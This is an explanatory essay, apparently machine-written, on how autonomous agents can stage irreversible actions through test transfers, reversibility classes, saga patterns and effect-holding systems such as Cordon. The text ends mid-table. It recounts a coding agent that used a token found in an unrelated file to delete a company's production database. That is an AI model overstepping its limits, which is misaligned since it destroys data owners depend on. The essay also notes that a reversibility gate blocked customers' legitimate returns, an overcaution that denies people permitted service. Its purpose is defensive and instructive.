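# Staged commitment: how autonomous agents can approach irreversible actions in small steps

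## What staged commitment is and why it can limit losses

Staged commitment means taking a smaller, cheaper or more reversible step before an irreversible action, checking the result, and going further only if it is favourable. Autonomous agents now send payments, delete files and publish messages, and they can do any of these wrongly in a second or two.

An agent that pays a company's suppliers is about to send one of them $100,000 in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep a fixed price, here one US dollar). The agent has copied the supplier's wallet address from the company's records. The amount matches the invoice, the address is on the list of approved recipients, and a simulation of the transfer runs without an error. But the company has never paid this address before, and if anything about the destination is wrong, even if only the blockchain, nobody can reverse the transfer.

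Under Circle's *USDC Terms*, the company cannot reverse or recall a transfer, even though it issues the token, and the sender bears the loss from a wrong address. Circle can block addresses that it links to illegal activity, but that does not return a mistaken payment. The money comes back only if somebody controls the receiving address and chooses to return it. The terms of Stripe's *Stablecoin Payments* also rule out cancellation and offer no dispute procedure like the one card holders have.

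An *agent* here is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools without a person carrying out each one. An action is *irreversible* when whoever would have to undo its effects cannot do so at acceptable cost and speed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, that state can be written back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. The payout fails the second condition because the company cannot restore its old balance on its own, even though it knows what the balance was. A refund from the supplier would be *compensation*, a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state, and it depends on the supplier's goodwill.

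A reader can discard a chatbot's mistake, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent's mistake changes the world in a way that persists after the conversation, and that the agent's later steps may build on it. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) identify the main risk for payments as letting adaptive systems make irreversible ones without proper controls. Most agent payments are still tiny. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a count by the firm Keyrock of just over $73 million in 176 million agent transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 41 cents. A $100,000 payout is far larger, so a single error could cause a substantial loss.

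### The loop

The $100,000 transfer is the *full action*, meaning the irreversible action at its intended size. A *probe* is a small step that the agent takes mainly to learn whether the full action would go right, such as a transfer of a few dollars to the same address. *Exposure* is the most the company can lose if everything up to a given step turns out wrong. It is a few dollars after the probe and the whole sum after the payout.

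The agent sends the few dollars and waits. Someone at the company, or the agent itself, then asks the supplier whether the money arrived, using contact details the company already had. The agent uses the answer to update its estimate of the probability that the full payout would go wrong. If the estimate falls below a limit that the company set in advance, the *commit threshold*, the agent sends the $100,000. If the answer helps but leaves too much doubt, the agent takes another small step and checks again. If the supplier has not received the money, the agent stops.

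*Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a June 2026 essay, named this pattern "progressive commitment". The essay starts from the fact that the usual safeguards don't consider whether a mistaken payment could be reversed. Spending limits and permissions establish whether the agent may pay, and a simulation establishes whether the transfer will execute. Progressive commitment gives the model reversibility as another factor to consider, without improving its reasoning itself, and requires more evidence when recovery is less likely.

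The essay credits careful treasury teams with doing versions of staged commitment by hand, and does not present the practice as new. For example, *SFC*, a checklist for people who manage cryptocurrency treasuries, requires a team to send a test transaction before it pays any new address, and at least two people to confirm a large transfer.

Banking has an older version of staged commitment, in which the rules require the sender to check a small step before going further. A company in the United States that wants to use a customer's bank account can first send "micro-entries", credits of less than $1 each, through ACH, the national network for bank transfers. Nacha (2022), which writes the network's rules, describes a common routine in which a financial institution sends two small credits and then one debit that pulls back the total. The sender must then verify the amounts with the account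 holder, who can see them in the account. Commerce Bank tells its customers that a sender that cannot complete this step is not allowed to send any further entries. Nacha (2023) also stresses that micro-entries are real payments, however small, so this kind of probe always puts some money at risk.

An agent can commit in stages and still fail to use what each stage reveals. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle on one reading of a task early and follow it for the rest of the run. They don't crash and their work looks coherent, but they have stopped revising. Such an agent could send a test transfer, get a puzzling reply from the supplier, and pay anyway.

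*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) examines the related question of how long a plan a language model should carry out before it observes again. Short plans let the model observe more often but require more calls to it, while long plans risk failed actions when an assumption proves wrong. The paper recommends long plans for familiar, low-stakes settings and short ones where the stakes are high and the setting is unfamiliar. A first payment of $100,000 to a new address therefore calls for a short plan.

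### Learning, capping the loss and testing a counterparty

A small step can produce information about the world, cap the loss if the action is wrong, or test a *counterparty*, meaning the person, firm or agent on the other side of a transaction. A test transfer both produces information and keeps the loss small, but not every small step does both.

Suppose the agent splits the $100,000 into ten transfers of $10,000 and sends them one after another without checking whether any arrived. If the address is wrong, all ten go to the wrong place, and the company's exposure reaches $100,000, the same as with a single transfer. The company also knows no more before the tenth transfer than it did before the first.

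Suppose the agent now waits for the supplier to confirm each transfer and stops at the first missing confirmation. The amounts are the same, but a wrong address now costs $10,000. The agent saves the other $90,000 because it checks for the first confirmation before sending the second instalment. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* makes the same point: "The value comes from information and context gain, not merely smaller size."

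An agent can also gain information without putting any money at risk. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) advises firms that connect their software to payment systems to use pre-validation services, where these exist, to catch errors before initiating a payment. A telephone call can also catch problems. In one scenario from HSBC's *Business account fitness series*, an employee who handles supplier payments receives an offer of an unusually good exchange rate, along with instructions to pay an unfamiliar account. He checks with his known contact at the supplier and learns, before any money has moved, that both the rate and the account details are fraudulent. The payout agent could likewise ask the supplier to restate the address and the blockchain it uses. These checks only involve reading or asking, so even a wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it.

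A spending limit, by contrast, caps the loss but doesn't show whether the address is correct. If the company forbids the agent to send more than $5,000 in total to any new address, a wrong address costs at most $5,000, whether or not anyone discovers the error. But a supplier with a correct address is still waiting for the other $95,000. To pay in full, the company has to lift the limit at some point, and without other evidence it would do so without knowing whether the address is right.

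Testing a counterparty requires a different kind of step. In the payout example, the supplier has already done the work, so the main doubt is whether the money will reach it. If the company had agreed to pay in advance, it would also be unsure whether the supplier would deliver. A test transfer would provide no evidence of that, because a dishonest supplier could confirm the arrival of a few dollars, or of ten instalments in a row, and then ship nothing. To get some evidence, the company could place a small first order that the supplier has to fulfil.

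The payments essay applies this to agents that buy data or computing from online services through many tiny payments. It recommends that the agent check that each payment bought a useful result before making the next, and that it stop paying a service that keeps taking money without delivering. A payment that clears shows only that the payment system works. Evidence about a supplier is also less reliable than evidence about an address, because a supplier can see the size of each order and behave well only on the small ones.

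### How a result changes the decision

Bayes' rule is used to revise a probability in light of evidence. The odds that the payout will go wrong, given the probe's result, are the odds before the probe multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is how likely the result would be if the payout were going to go wrong, divided by how likely it would be if the payout were going to go right. A confirmation from the supplier would be very unlikely if the address were wrong, so it sharply lowers the odds of an error. A notice that the blockchain has recorded the transfer should hardly change the odds, because a transfer to a wrong address is recorded too. The same supplier confirmation leaves more doubt about an address from an unsolicited email than about one from a signed contract, because the odds of an error were higher before the probe.

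Expected loss is the average amount a gamble would cost if it were repeated many times. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its cost and adding the results. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10. Probing lowers the expected loss because an agent that sees a bad result keeps the money, although the address is just as likely to be wrong. If the agent would send the $100,000 whatever the supplier replied, the probe would add cost without reducing the loss. Even a probe that could change the decision is worth making only if it saves more than it costs.

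*Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* accepts only part of finance departments' objection that companies could budget for an agent's errors, as they already do for fraud and write-offs. Budgeting works when losses come from many independent events that average out, but an agent's errors often share a cause. Imagine 100 payouts of $500, each with a one per cent chance of going astray. The expected loss is $500 in total. If the errors are independent, the company will most likely lose two payouts at most. If they would all come from a single faulty record, there is a 99 per cent chance of losing nothing and a one per cent chance of losing the whole $50,000. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so the company needs to watch its exposure too. A probe early in the run helps most in the second case, since one bad result can alert the company before the other payouts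 repeat the mistake.

### Staging one action and widening an agent's autonomy

A company can also give an agent more autonomy in stages. The agent might at first only read and draft, later act with a person's approval, and finally act alone. This resembles staged commitment, and people may well use both, but it changes the agent's standing permissions based on its record over many tasks. Staged commitment applies to a single action and relies on evidence about that action, such as whether the address and amount are currently correct, because even an agent with a spotless record can have the wrong address.

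A real loss shows the difference between them. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which its owner kept "in a box" for weeks. It could read and write, but it had no money and could not talk to anyone else. Then the owner gave it a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and the ability to trade. Strangers created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and put five per cent of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in its wallet. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and giving it to people who begged online.

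A malformed message made the agent's session unusable, and the owner had to start a new one. The agent recovered its habits from old transcripts, but not the knowledge that it already held 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterward. It mistook the entire balance for what it had just bought and sent everything in a single transfer. The owner put the value at about $450,000, while the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), lists $441,000.

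The owner had widened the agent's autonomy, though rather abruptly, and the uneventful weeks in the sandbox had given no evidence about how it would read a token balance. The transfer itself had no stages. A test transfer of a few tokens would probably not have helped, because the recipient's address was correct and the error was in the amount. A limit on the size of any one gift would have capped the loss. A free balance check before the purchase would have shown the agent the tokens it had forgotten.

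## Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

Probes take time and sometimes money, so an agent has to choose which actions to stage. If it mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one, it acts without sending a probe or waiting for a reply. The opposite mistake does much less harm. Take the $100,000 payout again, with a one per cent chance that the address is wrong, and suppose a test transfer costs $5 in fees and staff time. An agent that treats the payout as irreversible spends the $5, while one that treats it as reversible skips the test and faces an expected loss of $1,000, most of which a good test would have prevented.

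The name of an action is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. Closing a browser tab, for example, can be harmless or erase an afternoon's writing, depending on the page and the browser. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that held unsent drafts and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A rich-text editor came back empty in all three browsers, while a page that saved every edit locally lost nothing in any of them.

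Whether an action can be undone also depends on the actor's authority, since an administrator may be able to restore a file that the agent can only delete. Time matters too, because recovery windows close and other people start building on the result. Once an outsider has read a message, they still know what it said even if the agent deletes it.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. Each class describes a call that works as requested, made by a particular actor in a particular system.

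| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Running a simple read query on a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a saved earlier state | Committing a change in Git, a version-control system, and taking it back with a "soft reset" | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can drop again | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
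| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or offsets the effect | Sending confidential content to outsiders | Never without explicit authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration. Even if an audit log records the earlier state in full, the agent may be unable to write it back, or an outsider may already have acted on the change. R2 allows for some residue. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, a small database system, and then dropped it, an empty internal table remained. Most owners wouldn't mind, but the database was no longer exactly as before.

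An action with several effects belongs in the class of its worst effect, but people can still disagree about which effects count. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler scheme with four classes and lists a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Both classifications are reasonable for some emails. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the leak of a salary list. An agent that doesn't know which kind of email it is sending should assume that a correction won't fix it.

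The classes don't account for how much is at stake. A $3 test transfer and the $100,000 payout are both R4, so the suggested policy would stop an agent from sending either on its own. A company that wants its agent to probe with small irreversible steps has to authorise them in advance and cap their total.

### How far to trust a label

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. Developers can attach hints to an MCP tool about whether it only reads, whether it can destroy things, and whether it reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their own labels for 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 333 in R0 and 115 of the other 203, all of which change something, in R4.

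For 481 of the tools, they could also convert the developers' hints into classes by a fixed rule and compare these with the draft labels. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. For 85 of these, the hints gave the more cautious class, which mostly means extra requests for approval. For the other 33, the hints gave the less cautious class, which is more worrying. If approval is required from R2 upward, an agent that relied on the hints would run 20 tools without asking for the approval that their draft labels require, and 14 of those 20 are labelled R4.

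The draft labels may still be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi wrote them with AI assistance, and the only human review came from Sufi, who rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's proposals in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Agreement was lowest for the R1 label, where Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools drafted as restorable. Ratings from a single AI-assisted reviewer can't measure the labels' accuracy, but the disagreement is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that an agent can restore what it changed.

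Even a read can have effects, because an agent that has seen private data may leak it in the address of a web page it fetches. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs through a guard that treats outgoing calls as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the guard would have required approval before that action in all 29. A rule requiring approval for every write would have caught 18. The guard needed only nine more approvals than that rule across 1,209 ordinary runs, though its whole advantage came from counting web reads as possible leaks.

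### When an undo destroys later work

In another test, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's change by restoring the saved copy. In all four versions of the file, this restored the exact starting state and erased the colleague's edit. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that someone could resolve the conflict.

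Databases had the same problem. After the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it, dropping the table made the database look as it had at the start but also erased the colleague's row. In Git, when a colleague had added a newer commit after the agent's, the command that steps back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular recovery claims, so the cases don't show how often undoing goes wrong. They do show that after an undo, an agent has to check that its own mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there. They also show that R1 has a time limit. An agent that can undo a change cleanly in the morning may not be able to by the afternoon, which is a reason to look for errors right after acting.

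### Searching for a way back before acting

A table of labels classifies each tool in advance. The gate in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead waits until an agent proposes a change, then searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse it. The search uses a hand-written list of which tools undo which and the current contents of the database, and the gate scores every step between 0 and 1.

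An exact inverse gets the confidence score that the list's author assigned to it, usually close to 1. A compensating step has its confidence reduced by a percentage for what it fails to restore, so a step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10 per cent scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A step that permanently uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the whole score to 0. The gate refuses the call if the sequence scores below 0.80.

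Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six language models, most of them small. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.351 to 0.462 at the airline. The larger gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 at the shop, where the gate mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which the customers may well have been asking for.

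It isn't clear that searching for a recovery sequence helped. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues cut the list down to exact inverses. The airline had none, so the gate refused nearly every change, but the score still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 rise with the full list. The gate also never runs the recovery sequence it finds, so a wrong entry in the list can let an irreversible call through.

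An agent using staged commitment does better to treat a low reversibility score as a signal to probe and confirm than as grounds for refusing outright. A shop's customer with a faulty kettle, for example, still needs to return it.

### Where payment methods fall

The payment method alone can change the class of a payment. Card payments are the easiest to undo. A card payment is R2 if the seller has agreed in advance to refund it. If the seller refuses, the payer can still dispute the charge through the bank that issued the card, but the payment is then R3 because somebody else decides whether to reverse it.

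An ordinary US bank transfer through the ACH network is also R3. Under Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a sender can reverse a transfer only for specific errors and within five banking days of settlement. The receiving bank does not have to process the reversal, and may return it unpaid if the recipient's account no longer holds enough money. The sender's bank can also request the money back for any reason, according to Nacha's *RISK MANAGEMENT TOPICS* (2024). The receiving bank must answer within ten banking days but can refuse.

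Suppose the agent sends the $100,000 by ACH to the wrong account. If the company notices within the week, it can attempt a reversal. If it finds out a month later, when the supplier sends a reminder, it can only ask for the money back.

Instant transfers don't have even that short window. FedNow and RTP, the two US networks for them, settle payments in seconds and give the recipient the money at once. Lead Bank explains in its documentation that neither network supports reversals, only requests for a return. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* warns customers that they may not get the money back. An agent should treat an instant transfer as R4 because nobody has to return the money.

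A settled blockchain transfer is also R4. Zhai and colleagues list settled financial transactions as irreversible, along with unique data deleted without a backup. In practice, the money is harder to recover than after an instant bank transfer, because a bank holds the receiving account and can pass on a request to return the money, whereas a mistyped blockchain address may belong to nobody.

### The PocketOS deletion

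On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions. With a single call that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume that held the production database, which real customers depended on.

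When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. A language model can invent a plausible reason after the fact, so this explanation is weak evidence of the agent's reasoning before the deletion. Still, the guess it described would have made the deletion look safe.

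PocketOS lost access to its backups when the volume was deleted. Railway's *Backups* page includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane complained that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, the newest copy PocketOS could reach was three months old.

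PocketOS recovered all its data within about three days of the deletion, apparently from the offsite copies that Railway keeps in case of disasters. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back up "with all their data". Earlier, The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* described a partial restoration with significant gaps, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from recent months. Both reports match Crane's first post, which he wrote while Railway was still investigating.

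The rescue makes the deletion R3 in hindsight. Beforehand, PocketOS had good reason to treat it as R4, because it didn't know whether a usable copy existed and could not have restored one itself. Other customers couldn't count on the same help. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same call, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped data from inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard applied to volume deletions.

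Railway gave users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume from its dashboard, but no time to undo the same deletion made through its API. After the incident, it extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, so a label that accurately described the API call in early April was out of date by May. Later in 2026, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that a volume was still listed after several apparently successful deletions, and learned from Railway's support bot that it was in the 48-hour window.

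A read-only check would probably have stopped the agent. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* gives one query that lists a project's volumes and another that shows a volume in a specific environment. When meirelon ran such a query, it returned the service each volume was attached to. Looking up the volume's ID this way should have shown the agent that production was using the volume. The same guide warns that deleting a volume permanently destroys all its data.

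### Classifying an unfamiliar action

An agent that meets a call it doesn't know can start from R4 and lower the class only on evidence.

1. List everything the call would change, including backups, access rights and automatic notifications. Look up the target by its ID, since a name like "staging" may mislead. If the call changes nothing and sends no private data out, it is R0.
2. Check whether outsiders would learn anything from the result. If they would, keep the action at R4. If they could act on it in some other way, rule out R1.
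3. Name the recovery step, the person or system that can carry it out, and the deadline. Recovery that depends on somebody else's decision makes the action R3. If the agent can offset the effect itself at a known cost, it is R2.
4. Before accepting R1, confirm that a complete copy of the earlier state exists somewhere the call cannot reach. Restore it once as a test, and see what happens to changes that other people have made since.
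5. Use the class of the worst effect. If an answer is missing, or the system has changed since anyone last checked, leave the action at R4.

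## Ordering the steps so that the irreversible one comes last

A traveller asks an agent to "cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure." An agent that follows the words in order gives up the old seat before it knows whether it can get a new one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes leading models doing this. The models cancelled the flight, found no suitable alternative, and then told the user, who now had no flight, that the rebooking had failed.

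Suppose the next departure has a one-in-ten chance of having no suitable seat, and a stranded traveller would have to pay $600 for a last-minute ticket elsewhere. If the agent cancels the existing booking first, the expected loss is $60. If it checks for free seats first and stops when there are none, the remaining risk is that somebody else takes the seat before the agent books it. If that happens one time in 200, the expected loss is about $3. The airline can remove this risk too by holding the seat for a few hours.

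The agent can then turn the hold into a booking and cancel the old flight last. If the cancellation fails, the traveller has two tickets and may have to pay for both, but can still fly. Some airlines have a "change flight" function that swaps the seats in one operation. The agent should prefer it where it exists, because it never leaves the traveller without a seat.

### Why the irreversible step goes last

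An irreversible step can cause a loss if a later step fails. Suppose a task has one irreversible step, which costs $1,000 if the rest of the task fails, and four other steps that each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing. If the irreversible step comes first, the chance that at least one of the other four fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent, so the expected loss is about $185. If the agent does two of the four first and stops if either fails, the expected loss drops to about $88, and if it does all four first, the expected loss is zero.

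The agent can order the other steps by the same reasoning. Reads come first, because little is lost if one fails. Writes that the agent can reverse on its own, such as filling in a form without submitting it, come second. Holds, which temporarily reserve something that belongs to somebody else, come third. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for programmers whose software works across several services, also recommends running irreversible steps only after all critical checks have succeeded.

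Holds come late in the sequence because they expire. If an airline holds a seat for 20 minutes and the agent spends half an hour on visa forms, it may lose the seat. When seats are scarce, though, the agent should place the hold early, because someone else may buy the seat while it plans the rest of the trip. Microsoft suggests taking a short, time-limited lock on every resource the task needs, starting work only when all the locks are in place, and finishing before they expire.

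When a task has two irreversible steps, the one that is more likely to fail and would waste less if the other step fails should generally go first. Suppose a traveller wants a non-refundable $400 flight to a concert with non-refundable $100 tickets. The flight booking fails 2 per cent of the time, and the concert is sold out 20 per cent of the time. Buying the flight first wastes $400 if the concert is then sold out, for an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.20 × $400, or about $78. Buying the concert ticket first wastes $100 if the flight booking then fails, for an expected loss of 0.80 × 0.02 × $100, or $1.60.

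Putting the irreversible step last protects against failures elsewhere in the task, but not against an error in the irreversible step itself. A payout sent to the wrong address is lost even if every other step was completed first.

### Ways to postpone the commitment

An agent can often do most of an action now and leave the irreversible part for later. A *dry run* performs a command's checks without carrying out its effects. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a dry-run option that can catch a misspelt name or a badly formed setting. The simulated transfer in the payout example was also a dry run.

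A *draft* lets somebody inspect the complete action before it happens, though it only helps if somebody reads it. For example, an email in a drafts folder already has its real recipients, wording and attachments, and the only remaining step is to send it.

*Delayed deletion* makes data unavailable immediately but destroys it later, as Railway's 48-hour window does. A company can get much the same effect by making its agent move files to backup storage whenever it tries to delete them. The delay also shows whether any program still needs the data, because that program will break while the data is recoverable. But 48 hours could easily be too short to reveal a problem in a program that runs once a month.

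Hotels use an *authorization hold* when a guest checks in. The guest's card issuer sets aside an amount, and the hotel later collects what the guest owes, which is called *capture*, or releases the hold. Stablecoins can imitate part of this. In an example from *Accept Payments*, documentation for the Base blockchain, a buyer signs an authorization for 25 USDC to a named merchant, valid for 15 minutes. No money moves until the merchant submits the authorization.

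Unlike a card hold, the signature does not reserve the money. If the buyer spends it elsewhere first, the capture fails, so Base warns merchants that only a successful capture guarantees payment. The buyer takes a risk too, because the merchant chooses when to collect. The buyer can sign a cancellation, but it has to take effect before the capture. An agent that pays this way should finish its checks before it signs.

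This method would have an advantage for the $100,000 payout, because in Base's version only the named recipient can submit the authorization. The agent could send the signed authorization to its known contact at the supplier and let the supplier collect the money. If the company's records held an address that the supplier didn't control, the supplier's attempt to collect would fail and no money would move. The method wouldn't stop a fraudster who had changed the address in the records and was also posing as the contact.

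In *escrow*, a third party or a blockchain program holds the money until the agreed conditions are met. The seller can see that the buyer has paid in, and the buyer gets the money back if the seller doesn't deliver. Escrow therefore suits cases where the parties doubt each other. Its protection is only as good as the condition for release. If proof of postage is enough to release the money, a dishonest seller can get paid for posting an empty box.

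### Sagas and the point of no return

Many tasks have several steps that affect outsiders, and an agent can't leave them all until the end. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to handle such tasks, which they called a *saga*. A saga splits a long task into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each complete in itself, and pairs each one with a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, which offset the completed steps in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents.

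AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a holiday booking system. The system reserves a flight, then a car, takes the payment, and then confirms the flight, followed by the car. The reservations are only holds, so if no car is available, the system can release the flight before the customer pays.

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the step after which a saga can no longer be undone the *pivot*. Every step before the pivot needs a compensation, and every step after it must be safe to repeat until it succeeds. If the payment is the pivot in the holiday booking, the system must be able to retry both confirmations without creating a second car booking each time the connection drops. Programmers usually do this by giving each request a unique number, so that the receiving system can ignore repeats.

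The irreversible step therefore doesn't have to be last, as long as no step after it can fail permanently. In the earlier calculation, this means bringing the failure probability of each later step close to zero.

Compensation is the less dependable part of a saga. Microsoft warns that a compensating step can itself fail and that cancelling a flight may not bring a full refund. Undoing the earlier steps may also be the wrong response. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer has booked three flights when the system fails to reserve the hotel. Offering a different hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and Microsoft would leave the decision to cancel to the customer.

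Conventional sagas follow a workflow that programmers wrote in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes and can forget the early ones. Chang and Geng describe agents that book a flight and a hotel separately and leave the hotel booked after the flight is cancelled. Their system records completed steps, compensations and dependencies outside the model's conversation, and uses separate agents to check the work. Even without such a system, an agent can write down how it would compensate for each step before taking it. If it can't name a compensation, it has reached the pivot and should finish its checks before going on.

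### Holding back the effects of a whole task

Compensation deals with effects that have already happened. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that delays effects until the agent has finished and a validator has checked the whole task. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password for software). It summarises the logs, writes a note on the repair, and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is normal for the job, but together they may send the key to people who shouldn't have it.

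Cordon intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It puts file changes in a *shadow state*, a private version of the workspace that the agent can read back as if the changes were real. It holds messages, network requests and other outward effects in a queue called the *effect outbox*. Cordon also records which earlier results were used to produce each new one, so it can still trace the Slack message to the logs even if the agent rewords everything.

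At the end of a task, the validator checks where the information came from, where it would go, and whether the agent has the authority to send it there. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the queued effects, though some tasks need a person's approval first. If the task fails, Cordon discards the changes and the effects.

Releasing the effects carries its own risk. If the system crashes after sending a payment but before recording it, sending it again could pay the supplier twice. Cordon resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete, and otherwise marks the case for audit or compensation.

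Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a violation, such as leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file through a routine-looking command, or deleting a large number of files. An unprotected agent committed the violation in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, noticed five only afterwards, and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

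That score is probably too high, because the same team built Cordon, the 45 workflows and the adapted versions of the rival defences, and the rules Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. The result still shows that checking a whole task can catch leaks that are invisible in any single call, but the test didn't measure how often Cordon would catch a kind of mistake its designers hadn't thought of.

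Cordon's drawbacks were modest. On selected tasks from two public benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. It scored 90.0 per cent with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and 100 per cent both ways on Terminal-Bench, which uses command-line tasks. In the risky workflows, the mean time per task rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every request.

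Cordon also cleaned up after failures more reliably than Git. In all 15 trials, which were based on five scripted failures, it restored the files well enough for the task to continue. Git's restore and reset commands never did, and typically left 73 differences, largely because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking. With an added command that deletes untracked files, Git succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failures involved changed file permissions.

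*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that analyse data. The system keeps only the updates that pass validation and retries the rest, and it scored 10.6 per cent better than the best existing agents. This suggests that checking work before committing it can improve the work. However, the benchmarks measured the quality of data analysis, so they are weak evidence about preventing irreversible harm.

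### What an agent can't learn by waiting

Suppose the payout agent runs inside Cordon. The $100,000 transfer waits in the outbox while the validator checks that the address came from the company's records and that the agent has permission to pay. Both are true, so Cordon releases the transfer, and the money goes to an address the supplier can't use.

While an effect waits in the outbox, nobody outside can respond to it, so the agent gets no evidence about what would happen after release. A test transfer provides that evidence for a few dollars. The outbox is better for catching errors visible in the agent's own records and conduct, such as a leaked key or an unauthorised recipient. An agent can use both by sending the test transfer as a separate task and keeping the full payout in the outbox until the supplier replies.

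If an agent can reverse an action cleanly, it can get evidence from the outside world by trying it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services this way. The system records the state of the service, tries a repair of at most 20 commands, and compares severity scores from before and after. The score is a weighted count of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is no higher than before, the system keeps the repair. Otherwise it undoes the commands in reverse order and can try something else.

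In one example, the agent installs a faulty version of the software. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. This works only if the undo is reliable, so STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo or replaces it with one that does, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen, Pan and colleagues measured how much the undo contributed on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark with emulated cloud services. They ran the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

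| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved (of 13) | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
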